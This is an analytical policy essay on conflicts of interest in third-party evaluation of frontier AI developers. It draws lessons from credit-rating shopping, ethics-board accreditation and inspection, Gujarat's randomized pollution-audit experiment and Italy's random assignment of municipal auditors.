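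Bond markets offer better evidence because credit ratings are public and researchers can compare them with what later happened to the borrower. A rating agency grades the risk that a company or government will fail to repay its debt. The borrower usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one, because it makes borrowing cheaper. A borrower that gets opinions from several agencies may be able to publish only the most favorable one.

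Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled rating agencies that are honest but make mistakes. When a bond is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. When it is complex, their estimates differ more, so the highest one is more likely to be too high. Published ratings become inflated if investors don't account for the ones they never saw, even though no agency tried to please its client.

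If a client picks the highest of several ratings, that rating will be too high on average, even if no agency is biased. Suppose that agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one rating grade. The higher of two ratings will be too high by 0.56 of a grade on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of a grade, the highest of three will be too high by less than a tenth of a grade on average. AI evaluation is probably closer to the case with larger errors, since experts can test the same model in different ways and disagree about what the results mean.

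*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that may inflate ratings to win business and investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, competition between agencies can make matters worse because it gives an issuer more chances to find a favourable rating. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings during booms and when investors are more trusting. Licensing more firms to evaluate AI could create the same problem, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real issuers shop for ratings.

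Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only among bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

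This design is much stronger than comparing agencies that charge issuers with agencies that charge investors, because the benchmark helps to rule out changes in the bonds themselves. But it measures the effect of payment rather than shopping. Both agencies rated every bond in the comparison, so the result can't come from issuers hiding the less favourable rating. It is better evidence that an agency becomes more generous when it depends on the company it rates.

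Even that interpretation is open to dispute. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes at Moody's and S&P and argued that higher ratings reflected better information. A company may tell an agency more about its plans and finances when the two have a contract. The paper compared changes over time in the ratings of agencies that issuers paid and agencies they didn't. It found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

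Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and also give that client the benefit of the doubt. The finding on credit quality doesn't separate the two, because inside information may matter most for weak borrowers. The link with fees points more towards a conflict of interest, though companies that pay more might also share more information. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since a developer may give better access to an evaluator it has chosen and trusts.

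Changing who pays can also introduce a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that participants asked to rate companies biased their ratings towards the interests of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated and so better able to scrutinise the rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ample evidence shows shopping inflates ratings, but argues that ending payment by issuers would not make ratings accurate. Shopping can inflate ratings even when the full set of opinions is accurate, but preventing it won't correct opinions that were poor to begin with.

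### How an AI developer could shop

An AI developer has more ways to shop for a lenient evaluation than a drug company has when seeking an ethics board's approval. The developer can often choose who does the evaluation, what they examine, and what the public sees. In the table, "possible" means that a developer would have the opportunity, whether or not any developer has taken it.

| Form of shopping | How it could help the developer | Evidence |
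|---|---|---|
| Picking the firm | It hires an evaluator with a lenient reputation or weak tests | Developers do choose their evaluators; choosing one for its leniency is only possible |
| Narrowing the scope | It leaves out the model, period or question most likely to cause embarrassment | Documented control: OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, and the agreement excluded its safeguards; no evidence of motive |
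| Asking for changes | It presses the evaluator to soften a draft | Documented influence: METR changed emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments but stood by its conclusions |
| Commissioning several reports and publishing one | It hides the unfavourable verdicts | Possible, including under California's SB 813 |
| Not renewing | It replaces a critical evaluator when the contract ends | Possible |

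The documented examples show that developers can influence evaluations, but not that they did so to get a favourable verdict. OpenAI may have limited the dates to keep the investigation manageable, and it later let the evaluators see far more records. The bond models suggest that outsiders should worry about selection even when nobody has acted in bad faith. A company that publishes the report it finds most convincing will tend to publish a favourable one.

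Published reports have often lacked the information readers would need to notice that a client had shopped for a lenient reviewer. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. Their "integrity" item covered how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero on it, each with one point out of two. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute all scored zero. The scores measured disclosure rather than the quality of the work. METR's 2026 accounts of its work for OpenAI and Anthropic are much more open about the terms.

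Staufer and colleagues want each report to include an "audit card" with this information. The card would help people judge published reports, but it wouldn't reveal a report that the developer withheld or an evaluation that it ended early, because people would see the card only if the report were published.

### A register of every engagement

A register could fill that gap if it listed every evaluation as soon as the parties agreed to it. Each entry would name the developer and evaluator, describe the model and the questions, and give the terms of access, payment and publication. The evaluator would later add the date of its report or explain why there was none. Without early registration, a developer could wait to see the results before deciding which evaluations to mention.

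This would solve some of the problems that troubled the FDA. The developer and the evaluator could each file an entry with a public body, which could investigate any mismatch. The FDA had feared that a sponsor could break the rule unnoticed, but here a developer would need the evaluator's help to hide an engagement. The workload should also be small. If six frontier developers each commissioned ten evaluations a year, the register would gain only 60 entries, whereas American ethics boards review thousands of studies.

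The regulator and any later evaluator of the same model should be able to read unfavourable and unfinished reports. Suppose a developer can take a flawed model to three evaluators, each of which would pass it one third of the time if it knew nothing about the others. If learning of an earlier refusal cut that chance to 10 percent, the developer's chance of getting at least one pass would fall from 70 to 46 percent. The improvement would be smaller if the first evaluator gave no reasons. The new evaluator could record its provisional view before reading the previous report, to avoid copying earlier mistakes.

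Some of this information would have to stay confidential for a time, because an entry could reveal an unreleased model or an unfixed security weakness. The public version could use a codename and omit technical details until release, but it should still show that an evaluation took place and whether it produced a report. Several unfinished evaluations of the same model would give a regulator good reason to ask questions, though a single one wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since evaluators run out of time and developers cancel models.

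A register would miss some forms of shopping, such as a developer sounding out several evaluators before there is any engagement to record. Requiring evaluators to report formal requests they declined would catch some of this, but not informal phone calls. The register would show that a developer had narrowed an audit's scope only if the entry included earlier drafts of the terms. It also wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening its verdict to keep a client.

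If registration applied only to developers that volunteered for outside evaluation, it could discourage them from inviting anyone who might find a problem. The rule would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to have an evaluation. Where evaluation remains voluntary, the register could at least list developers that commissioned none, so that avoiding outside review didn't look better than getting a critical report.

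## Did accreditation and federal inspection fix the ethics boards?

A register would show which reviewers a client had approached, but not whether those reviewers did good work. In the United States, a private accreditor examines ethics boards that apply to it, and federal inspectors visit a small share of all boards. Both mostly look at procedures, and neither has found a way to tell whether a board makes good decisions.

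### How accreditation works

The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) accredits ethics boards and the research institutions they belong to. It is the only active accreditor of this kind in the United States. About 200 organisations there hold its accreditation, according to GAO. Most are academic, but all the major independent boards are accredited too. No federal rule requires accreditation.

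An applicant first compares its written policies with AAHRPP's standards, which draw partly on federal regulations. According to AAHRPP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a reviewer then reads the policies, forms and checklists and works with the applicant to revise them until they meet every standard. Site visitors interview staff and read minutes, letters from regulators and files on studies to see whether the organisation follows its policies. A council of people from accredited organisations then decides whether to accredit the organisation. The first accreditation lasts three years and each renewal five.

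Applicants know a lot about the visit in advance. They supply the list of people the visitors may interview, and can prepare those people beforehand. AAHRPP calls the interviews "open book" conversations, and staff can sometimes give an acceptable answer by saying they would consult a checklist. Renewal visits are generally remote. Under AAHRPP's procedures, the organisation sees a draft report after the visit and has 30 days to correct errors and describe any fixes.

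This approach suits an accreditor that wants organisations to improve, but it is a poor way to find a lenient board. A board could have an excellent policy on assessing risk, train its members to explain it, and still approve a dangerous study. Some experts and federal officials told GAO that accreditation focuses on paperwork and doesn't audit a board's meetings or decisions. The visitors do read minutes and study files, but mainly to check that the board followed its own rules.

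AAHRPP sometimes lets a new board with few real cases submit mock studies instead. The applicant provides a complete but invented file, and the board reviews it and shows AAHRPP the minutes. The exercise could test the board's judgement if AAHRPP wrote the file itself and hid a serious flaw in it.

### Who pays, and how many fail

Organisations pay AAHRPP to assess them for accreditation. In 2024, a North American organisation with up to 100 active studies paid $12,900 to apply and $5,960 a year afterwards, according to AAHRPP's *Application and Annual Fees*. One with more than 7,000 studies paid $90,800 and then $27,790 a year. AAHRPP keeps the application fee whatever it decides, but an organisation pays annual fees only if AAHRPP accredits it or defers the decision. A final refusal therefore costs AAHRPP future income, which is the same pressure that a flat fee leaves on an ethics board.

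Any one client can probably put only weak pressure on AAHRPP. Even if all but one of the 200 American organisations paid the lowest annual fee, $3,750, and that one paid the top rate, it would supply less than 4 percent of the total. A board that AAHRPP refuses also has no rival accreditor to try. AAHRPP depends more on the field as a whole, because accreditation is voluntary and many clients might leave if the standards became too demanding.

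AAHRPP also helps its applicants to pass. On its fee page it promises clients "unlimited consultation", and *Reaching Beyond Regulations* (2012) says an organisation that follows the staff's advice "will be well on its way to a successful accreditation determination." The council decides separately, which is a partial safeguard, but AAHRPP has still put effort into the applicant's success.

Outsiders can't tell how many applicants fail because, under its *Accreditation Procedures*, AAHRPP releases nothing about applicants whose accreditation is pending or withheld. An organisation that fails a standard at renewal can stay on the public list while it fixes the problem, and comes off only if AAHRPP puts it on probation or revokes its accreditation. Even a revocation doesn't necessarily mean a board did bad work, since AAHRPP also revokes accreditation over fees still unpaid after six months.

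Outright refusals are probably rare. AAHRPP withholds accreditation only if its council believes that an applicant won't commit to fixing problems or can't meet the standards within a reasonable time. In 2025, it accredited 10 organisations for the first time and renewed 65 others (AAHRPP, 2025). It is hard to judge how strict AAHRPP is from those figures without knowing how many applicants failed or gave up.

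### The three boards in the 2009 test

None of the three boards that GAO tested in 2009 had AAHRPP accreditation, as Marjorie Speers, who ran AAHRPP at the time, said in Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The test, in which Coast approved the gel and Fox and Argus refused it, therefore provides no direct evidence about accreditation either way. A reader of the blog post *IRB Stings & Accreditation* (2009) mistakenly thought that Coast was accredited and took its failure as proof that accreditation doesn't guarantee compliance.

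The blog post argued that accreditation was the best answer to the test. AAHRPP expects a board to obtain proof of a device's FDA status, demand detailed safety information, and record reasons specific to each study in its minutes. Coast did none of these things properly. A board that followed all three rules would probably have rejected the gel study, but an accreditor that visits every few years can't ensure that a board follows them on a particular study.

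Speers said that accredited central boards check researchers' credentials and that some visit research sites, whereas hospital boards often assume that their colleagues are qualified. She thought some hospital boards could have made the same mistake as Coast. She also said that many of AAHRPP's applicants were unsure what to look for in a plan for monitoring subjects' safety. Speers had an interest in saying that boards needed help, but AAHRPP had looked at hundreds of applications and knew the boards' weaknesses better than most outsiders.

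Others in the industry were more defensive. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, the head of Chesapeake, pointed to the two refusals and told Relias Media that there was "one bad apple". Erica Heath, who ran another independent board, complained in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) that GAO had picked "the low-hanging fruit of the industry" by choosing boards with light paperwork. But a dishonest sponsor would choose boards the same way. In the magazine's online poll, 83 percent of respondents thought the test was justifiable.

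### Registration without verification

*HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* reports that Speers was more worried that the health department had registered GAO's fake board. It also quotes GAO's Kutz as saying that a federalwide assurance "isn't an assurance of anything". The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) later added disclaimers to its website explaining that neither registration nor an assurance means that OHRP has judged a board competent.

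The department and the FDA had issued new registration rules in January 2009, two months before the hearing, and the rules took effect in July. Boards that review federally supported research or FDA-regulated products must now register and renew at least every three years, giving their contact details, the name of a senior official and the approximate number of active studies they review. The rules gave regulators a fuller list of boards to inspect, but they still don't cover boards that review only privately funded research outside the FDA's remit. OHRP also told GAO that it doesn't verify the study counts.

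Many of those counts are wrong. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered identical numbers for each of their boards, which totalled 301. One had added up the studies of its eight boards and reported the total for each one. Another had included studies that outside boards had reviewed. Both agencies use the counts to help decide which boards to inspect, so a careless entry can send inspectors to the wrong boards. A register of AI evaluations would have the same weakness unless somebody checked its entries against contracts or published reports.

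### Two large companies

Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of the drug research in FDA data in 2012 and about 50 percent in 2021. Their share grew partly because companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick reviews. Federal policy also contributed, because since 2020 most federally supported studies with several American sites have had to use a single board. GAO's experts said independent boards had more experience with this kind of review.

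Over the same period, the industry consolidated. Western, the board at the centre of the 2006 debate, merged in 2012 with Copernicus, the board from the Ketek affair, to form WCG. WCG has since bought four more boards. Chesapeake, which had taken over Coast's studies, merged with Schulman in 2017 to form Advarra. Chesapeake and Schulman had already bought six boards between them, and Advarra has added three. GAO estimated that only 19 of the 31 organisations with independent boards on the April 2021 register were still operating them by the time of its review.

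Private-equity firms back both WCG and Advarra. Such firms typically buy companies, expand them through mergers and sell them at a profit. Some people told GAO that this money had paid for better-trained staff and for courses that other boards could use. Most of the experts GAO interviewed feared that the emphasis on profit and speed had made these boards pay less attention to possible harm. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a July 2026 brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds policy research, presents this fear as GAO's own view, but GAO was reporting what interviewees had said. Neither group had measured how private equity changed boards' decisions.

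Consolidation could make it harder to shop for a lenient board. If each board wrongly passes a study 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, cutting the number of boards from five to two lowers the sponsor's chance of approval from 67 to 36 percent. But two companies competing for the same large clients have good reason to please them, and leniency at either one would affect a large share of American drug trials.

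### What inspectors look at

GAO's figures for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021 show how differently the two federal agencies inspect boards.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections over 12 years | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | About 133 | About 7 |
| Share inspected each year | About 13 percent of organisations with boards | Less than 1 percent of boards |
| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
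| Watches board meetings | Not part of the usual inspection | One or two |
| Result | 4 percent led to the most serious finding | 52 percent of routine inspections found that the board had broken rules |

The FDA figure counts only the most serious findings, while the OHRP figure counts any breach and comes from just 29 routine inspections, so the last row doesn't show that OHRP found worse boards. OHRP may also find more because its teams of eight to ten people examine more studies.

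Independent boards received the FDA's most serious finding in 7 percent of inspections, compared with 4 percent overall. This is weak evidence that they are worse, because the FDA chooses which boards to inspect partly by their past findings and workload, and it also inspects in response to complaints. OHRP provides even less evidence, because it considered its authority over independent boards unclear until 2018 and did not complete its first routine inspection of one until 2022, when it found breaches.

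The most common problems in the FDA's letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Minutes matter, since Coast's own minutes showed that it had skipped the risk assessment, but a board can keep excellent minutes and still make bad decisions.

OHRP does sometimes question the substance of a board's review. From 2004 to 2009, a trial at 22 hospital sites gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group. OHRP began investigating the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in 2011. In 2013 it concluded that the university's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. But this finding came four years after the trial ended, and OHRP put its compliance action on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks a form must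 mention, which still wasn't final in January 2023.

A routine inspection has a low chance of catching a bad approval. Suppose a board reviews 3,000 studies in five years and wrongly approves 30 of them. An inspector who examines three studies at random has about a 3 percent chance of picking at least one of the 30, and one who examines 40 has about a 33 percent chance. The inspector must then recognise the mistake, which is harder than noticing a missing signature.

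### Four recommendations, all still open

GAO's most important finding was that neither agency had examined how well ethics boards protect people, although the health department's inspector general had called for performance measures in 1998 and a presidential commission had made a similar request in 2011. The agencies had some excuse, because a board is only one of several protections and its effect on a trial's outcome is hard to determine.

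GAO made four recommendations in January 2023, and the health department agreed with all of them:

- OHRP should make sure that the study counts in its register are accurate.
- OHRP should assess every year whether it inspects enough boards.
- The FDA should do the same.
- The two agencies should bring experts together to find ways of measuring whether boards protect subjects, and use those that work.

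In May 2026, GAO still listed all four as open, although it considered the last two partially addressed. The latest progress it recorded was from mid-2024.

The FDA has made the most practical progress. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect every independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number, so concentrating on the few that review the most research makes sense.

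OHRP said in April 2024 that it would probably take two to three years to put in place a better way of choosing boards to inspect. The agencies had also formed a working group on effectiveness and gathered advice, but GAO was still waiting to hear that they had used any measure.

Arnold Ventures calls the inspections "a box-checking exercise" and warns that a board could pass one while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. It wants the health department to set performance standards, and Congress to fund better oversight and evaluate whether accreditation could help. Federal officials told GAO that they had no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

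### A higher floor and something to lose

Supporters of accreditation can reply that it raises the minimum standard. Accredited boards told GAO that it helped them fill gaps in the regulations and compare their practices with their peers'. A board that has never checked a device's FDA clearance will probably write a rule about it before AAHRPP's visit, and some members will follow it. This benefit is plausible even without a study to prove it. However, two unaccredited boards told GAO that they could meet federal requirements without the extra cost.

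A lenient board could also lose clients if it lost its accreditation. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) predicted that drug companies might prefer accredited boards. According to CenterWatch's *Four more earn AAHRPP accreditation*, all the major independent boards in the United States were accredited ten years after AAHRPP issued its first standards. This suggests that their clients had come to expect it. AAHRPP also charges less to institutions that leave all their reviews to accredited outside boards, so those institutions would have a reason to leave a board that lost its accreditation.

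Accreditation raises *L*, the loss a reviewer suffers if its leniency is exposed, but does much less to raise *d*, the chance of exposure. AAHRPP requires accredited organisations to report lawsuits, bad press and regulators' warnings within 48 hours, so it relies heavily on others to discover bad decisions, and regulators seldom look. If *d* is 1 percent, accreditation that adds $10 million to *L* adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of leniency, compared with the $5 million that honesty cost the evaluator with a $10 million client in the earlier example.

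### Accreditation for AI evaluators

Several schemes now set standards for AI evaluation, but most of them also check how evaluators work rather than whether their findings are right.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets competence and impartiality requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certifier could meet these requirements and still miss a dangerous capability, because certifying a management system doesn't require retesting a model. AEF-1 is closer to the work of frontier evaluators. Its conditions on independence, access and transparency make an accurate report more likely, but they don't show that a particular report is accurate.

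AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents. Desai reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the company AIUC now offer it together with SOC 2, an examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security. The combined offering includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Repeated testing can reveal that an earlier result was wrong or is out of date, which is more than AAHRPP's process offers. But if the same firm runs the tests each time, it may repeat its mistakes or keep protecting its client.

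Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor gets more private information and relies less on the developer's word. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

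The levels would make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. But they mainly address the risk that a developer deceives its auditor, and an auditor with complete access could still play down its findings to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues want separate measures against the second risk: standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for auditors, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing firms, and published studies of audit quality, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers.

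| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test whether an evaluator's findings are right? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and impartiality of firms that certify AI management systems | No |
| AEF-1 | An evaluation's independence, access and transparency | No |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and the behaviour of its AI agents | Partly, through quarterly retests, but a different firm would have to run them for an independent check |
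| AI Assurance Levels | The depth of an audit's evidence and its reliance on the developer's word | No |
| Published studies of audit quality, as Brundage and colleagues propose | The work of auditors | Yes, if the studies repeat some of the audits' tests |

Checking verdicts would be much easier in AI than in medical research because there are so few evaluations. With 60 evaluations a year, an accreditor could have other experts re-examine ten of them, chosen at random after the reports were finished. If those experts recognised leniency half the time, an evaluator would have about an 8.3 percent chance of being caught on each lenient report, which is the break-even point in the earlier example. The accreditor would need access to the evidence behind each report, and sometimes to the model itself, so developers would have to agree to this in advance or be required to by law.

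An AI accreditor would find it harder than AAHRPP does to live on its clients' fees. If ten evaluators funded it equally, expelling one would cost it a tenth of its income, which it could hardly afford. Raising at least part of the money elsewhere would be safer. The accreditor should also publish refusals, probations and the results of its re-examinations, so that a developer's customers and insurers could tell a strict evaluator from one that had merely kept its accreditation.

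## Does assigning or rotating auditors make them more truthful?

An auditor's reading of a factory's waste water is easier to check than an ethics board's decision, because someone else can sample the same pipe. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used such checks to test whether auditors report more truthfully when polluters no longer choose or pay them. The auditors did report more truthfully, but the experiment changed several things at once.

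### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage in an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered yearly outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

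Gujarat's system already had several safeguards on paper, including a form of licensing and a form of rotation. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Neither seems to have made the reports reliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

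### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they judged subject to the audit rule, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

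1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
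4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges were licensed to audit only a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. The researchers provided the money in the central fund, so the experiment did not test pooled funding in the strict sense, where the reviewed parties pay into the fund.

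Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the regulator never saw the results. This gave the researchers an independent measurement to compare with the auditors' reports in both groups.

### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors underreported pollution. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

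| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Back-checks that fell in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The last row shows the main result. Under the old system, back-checks found about 56 percent of readings within the limit, but auditors reported about 85 percent. The new system removed roughly four-fifths of that gap. The particulate figures show that some false reporting continued.

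Some audit firms worked under both systems, so the researchers could partly rule out the possibility that more honest auditors had volunteered for the new one. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared each firm's pollution readings with back-checks, because fewer plants had both. The difference was still in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

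About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four researchers' own research network, describes this as a 28 percent fall in emissions. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

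Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where a plant was less than 50 percent over. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would probably have brought one of these penalties. Similarly, an honest report on an AI model may change little if the developer can release the model anyway.

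Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assignment, because every plant in the new system received all the changes at once. The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately. A cleaner design would have included one group with assignment alone and another with back-checks alone.

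In the capture model from earlier, either assignment or back-checks could have been enough. Back-checks alone made exposure likely, since an auditor who makes ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, would avoid them all only about 11 percent of the time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that auditor assignment, back-checks and adequate fees need to be combined. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can still take a bribe from the plant. An auditor who faces back-checks but depends on plants for work still gains from a reputation for leniency. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor will be tempted to invent numbers.

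There is also some evidence about individual parts of the new system, though not from random variation. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system, where they had not expected checks. Both findings suggest that auditors responded to monitoring. Extra income alone did not seem to make auditors more honest, since audit firms that worked under both systems kept reporting low readings for clients who hired them directly.

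### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks, but they needed the High Court's permission and made no changes until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor plants can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

But the regulator was not doing back-checks in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, and none of them explained why. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have used their influence. J-PAL's case study says that the regulator adopted "the tested reforms" and does not mention the missing back-checks.

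Neither account reports whether audits became more accurate after the change. Since 2015, Gujarat has had assigned auditors and fixed fees but no back-checks, a combination the experiment could not test separately. A few hundred surprise measurements would show how well it works.

Other states were slow to follow. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme, then kept a system in which plants certify their own compliance. 3ie points out that neither state had a group of outside auditors to assign, whereas Gujarat had one because of a court order.

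India's environment ministry went further in August 2025, issuing national audit rules that provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Policy Circle lists auditors' capacity and independence among the tests the rules must pass. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. It is too early to judge the results, as India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* was still explaining to businesses how to prepare in December 2026.

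### Auditors drawn by lot in Italy

Italian municipalities provide a closer test of assignment because the government changed who chose the auditor without adding back-checks or raising the fee. Each municipality has one auditor, or three if it is large, to review its budget and advise on it. Before the reform, the mayor in effect chose the auditor for a three-year term, which could be renewed once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw.

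Two months before an auditor's term ends, the municipality notifies the local office of the Interior Ministry. A computer draws three names for each vacancy from a public list, and the municipality must appoint the first person who is eligible and accepts. About 20 percent of first-drawn candidates declined, mostly because they lived too far away, but fewer than 3 percent of municipalities needed a second draw. Larger municipalities can receive only more experienced auditors.

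In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared municipalities whose auditors' terms happened to end early with those still waiting for the reform. Before the reform, 57 percent of auditors were reappointed for a second term and 31 percent lived in the municipality they audited. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1 percent or less, and the share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 percent to 1 percent.

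Municipalities with a drawn auditor spent 9 percent more on repaying debt and increased their net surplus by 8 percent without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20 percent, apparently because they taxed property that had previously gone untaxed. The improvement was larger where the old auditor had been a local resident or there had been more corruption investigations.

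These results are encouraging, but they measure how municipalities behaved, not whether auditors' reports were accurate. The draw also brought in new auditors, who made up about 60 percent of the pool and accounted for most of the effect in small municipalities. They can't explain all of the improvement, because large municipalities, which had to take experienced auditors, improved too.

The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than where the auditor was in a final term. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that auditors had been lenient with mayors who could reappoint them.

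In a later summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the effects also increased with the auditor's expertise, which suggests that an assigned auditor may be less biased but less well informed. The reform was also politically fragile. In December 2019, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Why credit ratings never got an assignment system

American lawmakers nearly adopted assignment for credit ratings, where clients were often accused of shopping for high grades. In May 2010, the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker on structured finance products, which are bonds built from bundles of loans such as mortgages. A board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have chosen the agency that gave each product its first rating. The issuer could still have bought further ratings from agencies it preferred.

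The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead required the SEC to study the idea first. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, the SEC then had to set up the proposed system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public and investors. But the section also required rules only as the SEC found them necessary or appropriate, and set no deadline for them. The SEC could therefore take no action and never have to reject the idea openly.

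The SEC delivered its study on 18 December 2012. Orrick, another law firm, lists the three options the study considered: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that helps agencies rate products they weren't hired to rate, and different ways of paying agencies. The study recommended a roundtable as the next step but, according to *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, made no definitive recommendations. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. The new rules for rating agencies it adopted in 2014 did not include assignment.

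Both sides had lobbied the SEC. Its *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists meetings with Standard & Poor's in September and November 2011 and one with Franken in December. The list doesn't show that lobbying decided the matter, and opponents of assignment also had serious arguments.

The first worry was that a lottery would give a weak rating agency as much work as a strong one. A board could favour agencies with good track records, but bonds may take years to default, and agencies might all copy whatever method the board seemed to reward. Track records are even harder to judge in AI evaluation, because the disasters that would prove an evaluator wrong are rare.

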